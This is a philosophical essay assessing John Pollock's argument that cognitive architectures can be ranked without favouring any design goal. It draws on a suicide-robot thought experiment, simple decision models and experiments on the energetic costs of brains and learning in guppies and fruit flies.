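# Is there a goal-neutral standard for evaluating cognitive architectures?

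## Agents, cognitive architectures and the goals they are designed for

A cognitive architecture is the fixed organisation of an agent's perception, memory, reasoning and choice, as distinct from what the agent knows or wants. Human beings have one, and so do many artificial intelligence (AI) programs. People usually compare architectures by how well each does its job, which works as long as the job is the same. It is less clear how to compare them when the jobs differ. A robot that flies into a target and destroys itself has done what its makers wanted. An animal that did the same would have failed to leave offspring, which is what natural selection favours. A human being may care about neither hitting the target nor leaving offspring. By what common standard could one of the three think better than the others?

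The American philosopher John Pollock (1940–2009) believed there was a goal-neutral standard for evaluating cognitive architectures, or something close to it. His short argument rests on a particular view of what an agent is and what it means for an agent to be rational.

### Architectures and what they are for

The word "architecture" comes from computing, where it means the hardware that makes a machine programmable. In *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) apply the idea to the mind, defining a cognitive architecture as the fixed system of mechanisms that underlies and produces cognitive behaviour. An agent's behaviour also depends on its goal, surroundings and knowledge. They point out that if the architecture were perfect, these three would be enough to predict the behaviour. Psychologists mostly notice the architecture where it falls short, in slow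 responses, memory errors and bad decisions. If one delivery robot beats another because it has a better map, that is not evidence that its architecture is better, so a fair comparison would give both robots the same map.

Newell and colleagues also ask why one architecture wouldn't do as well as another, given that all of them are programmable. They answer with a list of ten requirements, including acting in real time, coping with a rich and changing environment, learning, using language, living in a community and having a sense of self. The list describes what human beings do, so it is a sensible answer for them, but it is not much help with a robot that has no community to live in and no use for a sense of self.

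In *Rational Cognition*, a book manuscript, Pollock adopts what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the design stance, which means explaining or judging a system as a solution to a design problem. Pollock asks how one would build a thinking agent and what one would be trying to achieve, rather than which ways of thinking strike us as rational. An agent's design goal is what it was built or selected to achieve. An agent can have a design goal without having a designer, since natural selection can shape an animal towards leaving offspring without anyone intending it.

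An agent's own goals are distinct from its design goal, though the two are easy to confuse. Pollock's *Evaluative Cognition* describes an agent's goals as ways it wants the world to be, or more precisely as kinds of situation that it values and believes may not come about unless it acts. A fox wants food and warmth. It cannot want to spread its genes, because it has no idea that genes exist. Yet spreading those genes is roughly what selection has shaped foxes for, and foxes that want food and warmth tend to do it. An agent can also achieve its own goals without achieving the design goal at all. A couple who use contraception, for example, may get exactly the life they want and leave no descendants.

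Pollock did not always use the same standard to evaluate architectures. In the abstract of *The Phylogeny of Rationality* (1993), he proposes to evaluate a system of cognition by its probable success in bringing about situations that the agent likes. According to Hitchcock's *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality* (1999), Pollock's 1995 book *Cognitive Carpentry* treats the basic problem as staying in existence and, for humans, perpetuating the species. *Rational Cognition* evaluates an architecture against its design goal, whatever that is. The difference matters because an agent that was content with almost anything would do very well by the 1993 standard but might be useless for the purpose it was built for.

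### The doxastic-conative loop

The agents Pollock describes all run through the same cycle, which he calls the doxastic-conative loop ("doxastic" refers to belief, "conative" to wanting and striving). Suppose someone wakes up in a cold house. She comes to believe, from what she feels and sees, that the bedroom is cold and the boiler is off. She then likes or dislikes her situation as she believes it to be, so she would be upset if she wrongly thought a pipe had burst. Because she dislikes the cold, she adopts the goal of a warm house, works out one or more plans for achieving it, adopts one after considering its side effects, and carries it out. Her action changes the house, she perceives the change, and the cycle repeats. Epistemic cognition is the part of the cycle that produces and maintains beliefs, and practical cognition consists of evaluating, setting goals, adopting plans and acting.

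Pollock defines a cognitive agent as one that implements this loop, and holds that only cognitive agents can be rational or irrational. This excludes anything that merely reacts to its sensors, and even a system that acquires new reflexes through reward and punishment, if it has no beliefs for its likes and dislikes to apply to. The loop can still include processes other than explicit reasoning. The teaching slide *Rational Agents* gives catching a baseball as an example of what Pollock calls a quick and inflexible module, a fast built-in routine, and describes reasoning as taking over where such routines don't apply and overriding them where necessary.

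Pollock holds that the main function of cognition is to direct what the agent does, and that epistemic cognition supplies the facts practical cognition needs. He concludes that we have to evaluate an architecture as a whole. On this view, we judge a method of forming beliefs by what it contributes to the agent's practical success, so we cannot evaluate the beliefs separately from the actions.

Pollock denies that believing is just one more thing an agent decides to do. To decide what to do, an agent needs beliefs about its situation. If it had to decide on those beliefs too, it would need earlier beliefs, and so on without end. He also observes that reasoning about what to believe handles ties differently from reasoning about what to do. If Jones tells you it is raining, Smith tells you it isn't, and you trust them equally, it is reasonable to withhold belief. But the donkey of the medieval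 tale, which starved halfway between two equally good bales of hay because it could not choose, should have picked one at random. The argument seems right to me, and it shows that a belief can serve action without being an action.

[Correction to the paragraph above: its last sentence came out garbled. It should read: "A belief can therefore serve action without being an action."]

Hitchcock objects that not all inquiry serves action. The early Greek cosmologists wondered what shape the earth has and why it stays where it is, and they had no practical use for the answers. The objection counts against the claim that each piece of inquiry serves some practical interest of the inquirer. It counts less against a claim about design, because a general disposition to be curious might benefit an agent even if most of what it discovers is useless. In a later article, *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*,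 Hitchcock adds that Pollock's model is solipsistic, egoistic and unsocial. Pollock grants part of this in *Rational Cognition*, where he suggests that moral constraints may solve the coordination problems of agents who live together. The omission matters because many design goals depend on other agents' cooperation.

### Human rationality as know-how

Calling an agent rational means judging its thinking by some norm. Philosophers usually look for these norms by proposing a general principle and testing it on examples. The Nicod principle says that observing As that are Bs supports the conclusion that all As are Bs. Nelson Goodman refuted the unrestricted version by inventing the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and was first examined before the year 2000, or if it is blue and was not. Every green emerald examined before 2000 is also grue, so the principle supports "all emeralds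 are grue" as strongly as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, the ones first examined later are blue. Everyone who looks at the example agrees that this is bad reasoning, which raises the question of what they base that judgment on.

Pollock compares human reasoners to speakers of a language. Speakers leave sentences unfinished and fill them with "um", but they can still judge which sentences are grammatical, and linguists test theories of grammar against those judgements. Following Noam Chomsky, linguists call the speakers' know-how competence and their actual speech performance. Pollock thinks that people also have know-how for thinking, that most of it is probably innate, and that people can often tell when they are departing from it. He takes philosophical intuitions to be judgements of this kind about reasoning. He uses "human rationality" to mean conformity to the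 norms built into this know-how, so a theory of human rationality is a competence theory.

So a norm nobody could comply with is not a norm of human rationality. Pollock's example is the instruction to consider every possible action and choose the one with the highest expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). There are infinitely many possible actions, so no real agent can consider them all.

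It also follows that common mistakes need not count against human competence. In a card test that Pollock takes from the psychologist Peter Wason, subjects see a red card, a black card, a spade and a diamond, and say which cards they need to turn over to test whether all the red cards are diamonds. Most choose the red card and the diamond. They should choose the spade instead of the diamond, because the spade would refute the hypothesis if its other side were red, while nothing on the other side of the diamond could refute it. Pollock argues that people must have the relevant know-how, since they see their mistake once someone explains it.

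A problem with that reply is that a mistake nobody could ever recognise would not count as a mistake by the norms of human rationality. Hitchcock raises a similar worry. An accurate description of how cars respond to the steering wheel doesn't settle whether a steering wheel is a good way to control a car. Human reasoning may likewise contain leftovers as useless as the appendix, since natural selection does not guarantee that every part of it is useful.

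### Generic rationality

Pollock has his own reason for wanting a broader concept. He reads the psychological evidence as indicating that people find modus ponens (inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P") natural from the start, but have to learn modus tollens (inferring "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q"). An example of modus tollens is inferring that it did not rain because the path would be wet if it had, and the path is not wet. Pollock considers an artificial agent that duplicates human cognition except that modus tollens is one of its primitive rules, meaning that it doesn't derive the rule from others. He says that we would not regard this agent as irrational, even though it departs from human norms.

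The example doesn't depend much on the psychology, since any harmless difference in built-in rules would do. But it is an easy case, because modus tollens is valid and a person can reach the same conclusions by supposing P, deriving Q and noticing the contradiction with not-Q. An agent with a primitive rule that infers P from "if P then Q" and "Q" would also depart from human norms, and few people would excuse it. So the example shows that some departures are innocent, but it doesn't provide a way to tell which.

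The design stance is supposed to provide a goal-neutral standard for evaluating cognitive architectures. Pollock attributes generic rationality, which agents built differently from humans could also have, to any agent that solves the same design problem as the human architecture. He expects logic and feasibility to fix much of the general structure, and the details to vary. But applying this standard requires specifying the design problem, and Pollock concludes that no design goal is privileged. Survival is the obvious candidate, but for living things the spread of the genome fits natural selection better, and neither goal suits what he calls a kamikaze robot warrior.

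### What OSCAR was meant to show

Pollock, a professor of philosophy and cognitive science at the University of Arizona, thought that armchair theories of rationality went wrong in the details. In the mid-1980s he began the OSCAR Project to formulate a general theory of rational cognition and implement it in an artificial agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The OSCAR Project* quotes his view that a theory of rationality must be implementable to be correct. Pollock's late overview, *OSCAR*, describes the architecture as fully implemented and built around a reasoner whose conclusions later arguments may overturn, although work on planning with probabilities and values was still under way.

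A running program can show that one design works, but not that other designs would do worse or that the same design would suit every purpose. Pollock was also more cautious about design goals when discussing OSCAR than in his general argument. On the project's website, he separates goal-oriented agents, which have a narrow task and may do it in any way that works, from anthropomorphic agents such as OSCAR, which help people think and so must be rational by human standards. In *Rational cognition in OSCAR*, Pollock (2000) warns that if rational thinking is treated as the design goal of anthropomorphic agents, any measure of success at it would presuppose standards for judging the agent's individual cognitive acts. Success at the design goal therefore cannot explain rationality in these agents.

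### The question

One question is whether the architectures of all agents that implement the doxastic-conative loop can be ranked without favouring some design goals over others. The comparison holds fixed what the agents know and the environment they act in, while the design goal varies over everything that such agents could be built or selected to achieve. If such a ranking exists, a second question is whether a high rank makes an agent rational or only useful for many purposes. Pollock thought that there was a relatively neutral ranking and that it generated a generic concept of rationality, because a few features, such as sophisticated representation, reasoning and long-range planning, seemed to him to help with a wide range of design goals.

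## Pollock's argument for a neutral standard

Pollock makes the argument in two paragraphs of the opening chapter of *Rational Cognition*. The draft is undated, but it cites a 1998 paper and refers to 2000 as a future year. *Bahia Blanca*, a seminar page, lists the chapter as part of "a book in the works" next to a paper for a 1999 conference, so he probably wrote it around 1999. Pollock's list of *Publications* (2013) contains no book of that title, but he did publish the distinction between human and generic rationality, in a section of that name in the first chapter of *Thinking about Acting* (2006). The argument is best read charitably, as a sketch he might have tightened later.

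A few years earlier, Pollock had worked with a single design problem. According to Hitchcock, *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995) grades agents by how they act to make their own survival more likely, from those that only react to what they sense to those that run the whole doxastic-conative loop. If all these agents have survival as their goal, comparing them takes no special argument, because a designer could put them in the same environment and see which lasted longest.

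*Rational Cognition* also begins with survival, but Pollock introduces it there as one possibility and says that he will generalise from it. Survival can conflict with the spread of the genome (a Pacific salmon dies soon after spawning), and neither is the purpose of a robot warrior. But without survival as the common goal, he needs some other way to justify ranking one architecture above another. His argument runs roughly as follows:

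1. We can assess a cognitive architecture by how well it achieves its design goal.
2. Survival, spreading the genome and a suicide robot's mission are all possible design goals, and none of them is privileged.
3. For many design goals, an agent that pursues its goal by running the doxastic-conative loop in a complex and uncooperative environment will probably work better if it has sophisticated mental representation, can reason both deductively and defeasibly, and can plan far ahead.
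4. So there is a relatively neutral perspective from which to evaluate cognitive architectures.
5. So there is a generic concept of rationality.

Defeasible reasoning reaches conclusions that are reasonable to accept but may have to be withdrawn when the reasoner learns more. Pollock says only that his premises "suggest" a neutral perspective, so his own argument is defeasible too. Showing that the premises could be true and the conclusion false therefore doesn't refute it. The argument's strength depends on how well the premises support the conclusion, and which version of the conclusion they support.

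### The suicide robot

Pollock uses the robot warrior to argue that no design goal is privileged, and he also claims that it would benefit from the same cognitive features as an animal.

Suppose engineers build a robot to fly across defended territory and destroy a radar station by crashing into it. If the robot runs the doxastic-conative loop, it has beliefs about where the station and the guns are, it dislikes being far from the station, and it makes and revises plans for getting there. It also has to survive until it arrives. For most of the flight, it faces many of the same problems as an animal crossing the same territory, and the same abilities help. It needs to tell a decoy from the real station, and to revise its beliefs when a valley that looked safe turns out to be dangerous.

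This overlap is probably the best support for step 3, but it is incomplete. The robot never has to provide for next year, and it has no later use for what it learns on its final approach. Engineers who cared only about the mission would put less into memory and long-range planning than engineers who wanted the robot to last, and might put more into armour instead. Pollock says his claim about the features is equally true of biological agents and robot warriors. That may be so, but the features could still be much more useful to one than to the other.

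The robot is weaker evidence that no design goal is privileged, because it shows only that design goals differ. People play chess for money, for company or to cheer up a child, but we still judge their moves by whether they help to win, because winning is the aim of the game. Perhaps cognition has an aim in the same way. The obvious candidates are true belief and the satisfaction of the agent's own likings. Pollock rules out true belief, because he values beliefs only for what they contribute to practical success.

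Pollock doesn't mention the satisfaction of likings as a candidate. This is odd, because he had used it as the standard in *The Phylogeny of Rationality* and every agent that runs the loop tries to make the world more to its liking. But he could reasonably reply that an agent's dispositions to like and dislike things are part of its architecture. The engineers choose them for the sake of the mission, just as they choose the size of its memory, and they can choose badly. They would want to redesign a robot that liked city lights better than radar stations, however content it was.

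### Many, probably, relatively

Pollock claims that the features help with "many different choices of design goal", which is not all of them and may not be most. There are endlessly many possible design goals, so planning could help with many of them and not help with just as many others. He also says that the agent will "probably" work better. This might mean that the features raise the chance of success at a given goal, or that Pollock is fairly confident that they help. Either way, he doesn't say how much they help. If planning helps slightly with a hundred goals and ruins performance on one, whether it is worth having depends on how much that one matters.

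The premise also has conditions. Besides the condition on the environment, the agent must be "intended to achieve its design goal by implementing the doxastic-conative loop". This excludes a missile that reaches the radar station by homing in on its signal, with no beliefs or plans, even if it is cheaper and more reliable than the robot. So step 3 implies only that certain equipment helps an agent that is going to achieve its goal by thinking, not that thinking is a good way to achieve most goals. That makes the premise easier to believe, since an agent that works by forming beliefs obviously needs decent means of forming them.

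Another gap in the argument is that step 3 compares an agent that has the features with one that lacks them, while step 4 is about evaluating whole architectures, which differ in many ways at once. In his review of *Thinking about Acting*, Adam Morton raises a related worry about Pollock's account of decision-making, pointing out that a combination of maximally efficient procedures may not itself be maximally efficient, and that an efficient routine may be harder to follow without slips. He also doubts that there is a single best compromise between thinking hard about particular actions and thinking hard about the overall direction of one's life. Similarly, two architectures might both have everything on Pollock's list but divide their time and memory differently, and step 3 doesn't help a designer choose between them.

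The word "relatively" in step 4 is appropriate, because a perspective can be more neutral than judging everything by survival and still favour some goals over others. How much this qualification weakens the claim depends on what "neutral" means.

### Three kinds of neutrality

A standard for ranking architectures could be neutral in at least three ways:

- Neutral by dominance: one architecture ranks above another only if it does at least as well for every design goal, and better for some. Nobody could then complain that the ranking favours someone else's goal.
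- Neutral by averaging: one architecture ranks above another if it does better on a weighted average over design goals.
- Neutral by independence: the standard does not get its authority from any design goal or set of them. Logical validity is an example of something similar, since whether an argument is valid doesn't depend on what anyone wants to use it for.

An invented example helps to show how far apart these are. Imagine three agents that all run the loop. The planner has a rich picture of its surroundings, reasons about it and plans ahead. The modeller does the same without planning ahead. The reflex agent runs the loop in the most rudimentary way possible. It believes that a door is open or shut, dislikes its being open, and has a fast built-in routine for shutting it. Here is how well each does, out of 10, when its makers build it for each of four goals:

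| Architecture | Survival | Spreading the genome | Suicide mission | Guarding one door | Average, equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | 7 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6.25 |
| Modeller | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Reflex agent | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4.5 |

The planner beats both rivals at three of the four goals, roughly as we would expect from step 3. But it is the worst of the three at guarding the door, perhaps because it hasn't finished planning when the intruder arrives. No architecture dominates any other, so a dominance standard leaves all three unranked.

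The scores are made up, but there is a reason to expect something similar in real agents. According to *Rational Agents*, quick, inflexible modules have the advantage of speed and reasoning has the advantage of flexibility, and some jobs need speed much more than flexibility. Pollock could reply that a well-designed agent has both, with reasoning in charge of quick modules, so the planner could have a door-guarding module too. That would raise its score, but the designers would have to add a module for every job of this kind, and even then dominance would fail if the planner did slightly worse on just one of them.

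Averaging does produce a ranking, and with equal weights the planner comes first. The trouble is that someone has to choose the weights. Let *w* be the weight on guarding the door, and let the other three goals share the rest equally. The planner's average is then 7 − 3*w* and the reflex agent's is 3 + 6*w*. These are equal when *w* is 4/9, and above that the reflex agent wins. (The modeller never comes first, whatever the weights on the four goals, even though neither of the others dominates it.)

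Even if giving one door nearly half of all the weight is excessive, the planner can lose its lead under equal weighting, depending on how we count goals. Suppose we list guarding the front door, guarding the back door and guarding the garden gate as separate goals, and each agent's score is the same for all three. There are now six goals, and with equal weights the reflex agent averages 6 and the planner 5.5, so the order has changed although no agent has got better or worse at anything.

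Pollock could say that guarding a door isn't one of the "many" goals he had in mind, or that a door guard's environment is too simple. Either answer might be fair, but in both cases he would be giving the goal little or no weight, and he would need a reason that didn't already assume that planners are better.

Changing the scores wouldn't make the standard neutral by independence. Step 1 measures an architecture by its success at the design goal, so planning counts in an agent's favour because it serves design goals. That remains true even if planning serves a great many of them, just as money is useful for almost any purpose but useless to someone who has none. Even an architecture that dominated all the others would rank first because of the goals it served.

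Pollock's wording seems to fit best with a modest version of averaging, on which the ranking stays the same over a wide range of reasonable weights. If this were true of actual agents, it would help engineers who had to choose an architecture before knowing its purpose. But this version still requires an account of which weights are reasonable, and Pollock doesn't offer one.

### Whose design problem?

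Shortly before the argument, Pollock gives his other definition of generic rationality, which ties it to the design problem behind the human architecture. It isn't obvious that this definition picks out the same agents as the neutral perspective.

If the human design problem is the one natural selection worked on, it is roughly the problem of spreading a human genome. The definition would then give that goal the privileged position Pollock denies to every goal. The robot warrior would also fail to be generically rational however well it thought, since it leaves no descendants and has no reason to. Pollock can hardly want this, because the robot is his own example of an agent the neutral perspective covers.

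A more charitable reading is that the human architecture solves the much more general problem of achieving some design goal or other by running the loop in a difficult environment. Robot warriors face that problem too. Pollock gives this reading some support, since he starts from survival and says that he is going to generalise. Humans would then be just a familiar example of a solution, as a bicycle is a familiar example of a vehicle. But engineers could not build to the specification "achieve your goal, whatever it is". They would need to know which goals to prepare for and how much each one matters, which is the problem of choosing weights again.

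The definitions also differ in form. An agent either solves a design problem or doesn't, and barely solving it still counts. Pollock says at the start of the chapter that agents can be more or less rational, so he needs a definition that allows for degrees, which a ranking could provide.

Pollock's standard might also use human beings as the yardstick in a less obvious way. People are unusually good at elaborate representation, explicit reasoning and long-range planning compared with other animals. Pollock openly draws his ideas from humans, writing that they are the only existing system we can look at for most sophisticated cognitive tasks. He thinks this does little harm, since he expects logic and feasibility to dictate much of the design anyway. But a design may seem inevitable because it is the only one anyone has studied. In a later paper on OSCAR, Pollock says he aims to build agents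 of human-level intelligence that can operate in environments of real-world complexity. This is a sensible aim for an engineering project, but "human-level" is a comparison with one particular architecture.

In *Contemporary Theories of Knowledge*, Pollock and Cruz (1999) apply Pollock's demand for implementability to theories of knowledge. This test avoids both problems, since it doesn't favour any design goal or refer to human beings. But it can't rank the planner, the modeller and the reflex agent, because all three would pass.

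### Hitchcock's objections

Giving up survival as the basic design problem answers some of Hitchcock's criticisms of *Cognitive Carpentry*. For example, it helps with the point about the Greek cosmologists. If survival is the design goal, idle curiosity like theirs looks like a by-product or a fault. If no goal is privileged, such curiosity is less of a problem, since someone could build an agent solely to find out how the world works. The drawback is that this reply allows any goal at all, including guarding one door.

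He also argues that we can't justify human ways of reasoning by appealing to evolution, because scientists relied on those same ways of reasoning in developing and defending evolutionary theory. He compares this with the logician Gottlob Frege's arguments against basing logic on psychology. The best reply is probably that the design stance doesn't require anyone to trust evolution. Engineers can build two agents, give them the same job and count how often each succeeds. They use human reasoning to count, but this doesn't settle the result in advance. Psychologists, for example, used human reasoning to discover how badly people do on Wason's card test. A flaw that affected every human method of checking would escape notice, but that is a problem for any standard that humans apply.

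The complaint that Pollock's model leaves out other agents is harder to answer. Hitchcock gives the example of a parent who doesn't care whether the baby is healthy or sick. The model permits no rational criticism of this indifference, because everything depends on what the agent itself happens to like. Hitchcock concludes that, morally speaking, Pollock's rational agent is "a monster".

Judging the architecture by its design goal helps in some cases. Indifference to the baby is a design fault if the goal is to spread the genome or if the agent is a robot nurse, but not if the agent is a robot warrior. Someone who wants to stay neutral between design goals therefore has no general ground for criticising that indifference. Whether this is a defect depends on whether one expects rationality to include morality. Pollock leaves that open. He says that the dominant view restricts practical cognition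 to self-interest, but that nothing in the definition of practical cognition requires this.

Pollock could agree that his agent ought to be able to talk to other agents and join them in making decisions. Cooperation serves many design goals, so by his own test these abilities belong on the list with representation, reasoning and planning. But an agent that works on another planet, out of contact with anyone, would gain little from either ability. Whether the two abilities belong on the list therefore depends on how many such agents we count and how much we care about those agents' purposes.

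## Complex environments and the costs of cognition

Pollock claims that representation, reasoning and long-range planning help with many design goals, but only for agents in "a complex and uncooperative environment". He needs the condition because an agent that always found everything it needed in the same place would have little use for plans. But if the condition is to support a neutral standard, we should be able to say which environments are complex without first saying what the agent is for.

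In *Naturalism and teleology*, Godfrey-Smith (1996) proposes a more general connection between cognition and complexity, called the environmental complexity thesis. According to this thesis, the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with complexity in its environment. "Function" here means what cognition is for, as the heart is for pumping blood. An animal that lives on berries has to tell ripe ones from unripe ones and find its way back to the bushes. If every berry were ripe and the bushes grew everywhere, it would need neither ability.

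This thesis is weaker than Pollock's claim because it leaves open what kind of cognition an agent needs. According to a review in Times Higher Education, it doesn't depend on any particular theory of how the mental machinery works. Lyon even applies it to bacteria in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*. Microbiologists already use the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome as a sign of how complex its surroundings are, and Lyon uses some of these signalling systems as a rough measure of how complex its behaviour is. Bacteria presumably don't reason deductively or make long-range plans, so some organisms cope with complexity without anything on Pollock's list. Pollock could fairly reply that bacteria don't run the doxastic-conative loop, but then complexity alone doesn't explain why his features help.

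Which kinds of complexity count also depends on the goal. A cliff may contain millions of crystals, no two alike. A goat climbing it can ignore them all, but a robot built to collect rare crystals cannot. In *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024) make the general point that complexity arises because the outcomes of actions depend on the state of the environment, and isn't solely a feature of the environment itself. How much an outcome matters depends on the goal.

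### When flexible behaviour pays

In *Adaptive plasticity* (1996), another chapter of the same book, Godfrey-Smith asks when an organism should use imperfect information about its surroundings and when it should ignore that information and always do the same thing. The biologist Nancy Moran and the philosopher Elliott Sober worked on the same trade-off. A very simple model shows what the answer depends on.

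Suppose a robot photographs wildlife in a valley. Each day, either deer come to the meadow or otters come to the river. The robot has to pick one of the two places each morning and stay there until dark. Let *P* be the probability that deer come. A day's pictures are worth *a* to the robot's owner if they show deer and *b* if they show otters. A day in the wrong place is worth nothing. Morning mist suggests otters and a clear sky suggests deer, and this cue is correct with probability *r* on either kind of day.

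A robot that always goes to the meadow earns *Pa* a day on average. One that always goes to the river earns (1 − *P*)*b*. A flexible robot, which follows the cue, is in the right place on a fraction *r* of both kinds of day, so it earns *r* times the sum of those two amounts. It therefore beats both inflexible robots only if

*r* > max(*Pa*, (1 − *P*)*b*) / (*Pa* + (1 − *P*)*b*).

If four days in five are deer days and the cue is right three times in four, then *P* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.75. Here are the average daily earnings for three owners, who all value deer pictures at 1 but care about otters to different degrees:

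| Value of otter pictures | Always meadow | Always river | Follow the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The first owner should buy the robot that always goes to the meadow, the second should buy the flexible one, and the third should buy the one that always goes to the river. Following the cue is the best policy only when otter pictures are worth between 1⅓ and 12 times as much as deer pictures. The valley, the animals and the mist are the same for all three owners, so whether the flexible robot is the best choice depends only on the owner's goal.

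A cleverer robot needn't act on the mist, though. If it knew the odds and what its owner wanted, it could choose the best of the three policies in each case, earning 0.8, 2.1 and 4.0. If this reasoning cost nothing, the robot would do at least as well as each simpler robot for every owner, which is what neutrality by dominance requires. So the model is no evidence that an ability to reason is ever a handicap in itself, and the case against reasoning has to rest on its costs.

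### Costs and hostile surroundings

In his next chapter, *The signal detection model*, Godfrey-Smith drops the assumptions that an organism can't change how reliable a cue is and that flexibility does harm only when it leads to wrong decisions. Turner and colleagues do the same in their model of a prey animal, which can either flee or carry on when it senses what may be a predator. The animal can evolve better senses, but they use more energy, even when no predator is near. Senses can use a lot of energy. A blowfly's retina, for example, uses 8% of the fly's energy.

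In this model, the animal that uses information competes with one that ignores it and defends itself all the time, like a jellyfish that never stops swimming briskly. If good senses required no resources and both kinds of error were equally common, the model's condition for using information would be the same as the inequality for the robot.

Turner and colleagues define an environment's complexity as how similar the losses from the two possible errors are, taking into account how often each situation arises. Complexity is close to 1 when fleeing from nothing causes almost as much total loss as missing a predator, and close to 0 when only one of the errors matters much. By this measure, the valley has a complexity of 0.25 for the owner who values deer and otters equally, 0.4 for the second owner and 0.2 for the third. So the valley would become more complex if the first owner came to value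 otters moderately more, even if nothing in the valley changed.

This is awkward for Pollock because, if he measures complexity this way, his condition on the environment already refers to the design goal. He could instead use a measure that doesn't refer to the goal, such as the number of different situations an agent might meet. But then the crystals in the cliff would count fully toward complexity, and it would no longer be clear why complexity should make cognition useful.

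The word "uncooperative" raises a further problem, because the same increase in danger can lead to more cognition or to none. In one example, Turner and colleagues start with animals that use information and then make the predators deadlier, doubling the harm from failing to notice one. The complexity of the environment falls from 0.86 to 0.43, because missing a predator now matters much more than a false alarm. If their senses and decision rules were already good enough to keep errors under control, the animals evolve better ones. If not, animals that ignore the information and always defend themselves replace them.

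The model is deliberately simple, with a single task and no learning, and it counts even a sponge's response to water currents as cognition. Its animals needn't run Pollock's loop, but a designer of an agent that does still has to decide whether to use the next kilogram for a better camera or for armour. In the model, the senses are worth improving when both kinds of error are serious, and it is better to favour one action when one error is much worse than the other. An engineer would need to know the goal before working out how bad either error is.

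### What brains and learning cost animals

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs*, tested whether larger brains leave animals with less energy for other things. They bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their body size. A later paper on the same fish, *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, describes the procedure. The researchers set up three separate populations of 75 breeding pairs. Because they had to kill a fish to weigh its brain, they let each pair breed first, weighed the parents' brains, and then bred from the offspring of the pairs in the top and bottom quarters.

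Fish lines bred for larger and smaller brains differed by 9% in relative brain size after only two generations, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones at a learning task involving numbers. But the fish bred for larger brains also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring, Bushwick reports in *Bigger Brains Come at a Cost*.

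The benefit is less certain than it first looked. Healy and Rowe disputed the inference from the task to better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). A later experiment, published as *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*, tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching. The gap in relative brain size had already reached 15.4% by the fifth generation, and the large-brained fish also had more neurons, but brain size did not predict how the fish went about learning. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello was wary of extending the original result beyond guppies. She told National Geographic, for *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, that she would like to see similar work on mammals such as mice.

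Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, kept populations of flies for 51 generations in conditions they expected to favour associative learning, in which an animal learns that one thing goes with another. The flies evolved to learn better. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, then found that larvae from the improved populations had become worse competitors. The larvae did worse whether or not they used the ability, so this looks like a cost of being able to learn rather than of learning. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, also reported a cost of using the ability.

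The trade-off also seems to work in the other direction. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that early in life, long-lived flies were almost 40% worse at learning to respond to smells, although the difference disappeared with age.

Other species don't all fit this pattern. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitoid wasps bred for fast learning. Under comfortable laboratory conditions, they lived as long as ordinary wasps, laid as many eggs and had similar fat reserves. The only sign of a disadvantage was that they gradually lost their edge in learning once the researchers stopped selecting for it. In *The quick are the dead*, by contrast, pheasants that were slower to give up a learned association after it stopped holding survived longer in the wild. This result is a correlation, so the slower birds may have survived longer for some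 other reason.

If natural selection had already struck a good balance between brains and guts in wild guppies, we would expect breeding for larger brains to do some harm, just as breeding for larger guts would. The harm therefore probably doesn't show that these animals would be better off with less cognition, which limits how much it should worry Pollock. The balance also depends on where the fish live. Large-brained guppies survived better than small-brained ones when researchers housed them with predators, so a tank without predators may hide some of the benefit a larger brain would have in a river.

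The experiments also tested abilities, such as telling numbers apart and linking a smell with a shock, that are quite different from those on Pollock's list, such as deductive reasoning and long-term planning. A robot has no gut that could shrink, so we would not expect it to face the same trade-offs, although its processors do use power, add weight and take time to run.

The size of a drawback still depends on the goal. Having fewer offspring is a serious drawback for an animal that natural selection has shaped to reproduce, but it would be no drawback for a robot warrior. A larger battery might reduce the warrior's range, but it would have almost no drawback for a robot that guards one door from beside a power socket. So even engineers who agreed on what a planning system required could disagree about whether it was worth having.

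### Forced moves and good tricks

If cognition demands substantial resources and still evolves repeatedly, its benefits presumably outweigh those demands in a variety of circumstances. Convergent evolution occurs when separate lineages independently evolve similar traits, such as the wings of birds and bats. In *The Mentality of Crows*, Emery and Clayton (2004) argue that intelligence evolved this way in apes and corvids, the family of birds that includes crows and jays. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived around 300 million years ago, and their brains differ greatly in structure. Even so, Emery and Clayton argue that apes and corvids share causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and the ability to anticipate the future, a set of abilities fairly close to Pollock's list.

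Dennett's distinction between forced moves and good tricks helps in deciding how much to conclude from cases like this. In chess, a forced move is one a player has to make because every other legal move leads to disaster. In design, it is a feature that something must have to do its job, such as the boundary between a living cell and its surroundings. A good trick, such as eyes or wings, is a feature so useful that many lineages are likely to evolve it, although others get by without it.

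Pollock sometimes writes as though the main features of human cognition were unavoidable. He describes abilities such as defeasible reasoning as "the only or the only obvious way" of solving certain problems, and infers that all sophisticated autonomous rational agents must share them. This follows if these abilities are the only way to solve the problems, but not if they are merely the only obvious way. For example, engineers who had seen only birds fly might have thought flapping was the only obvious way to fly.

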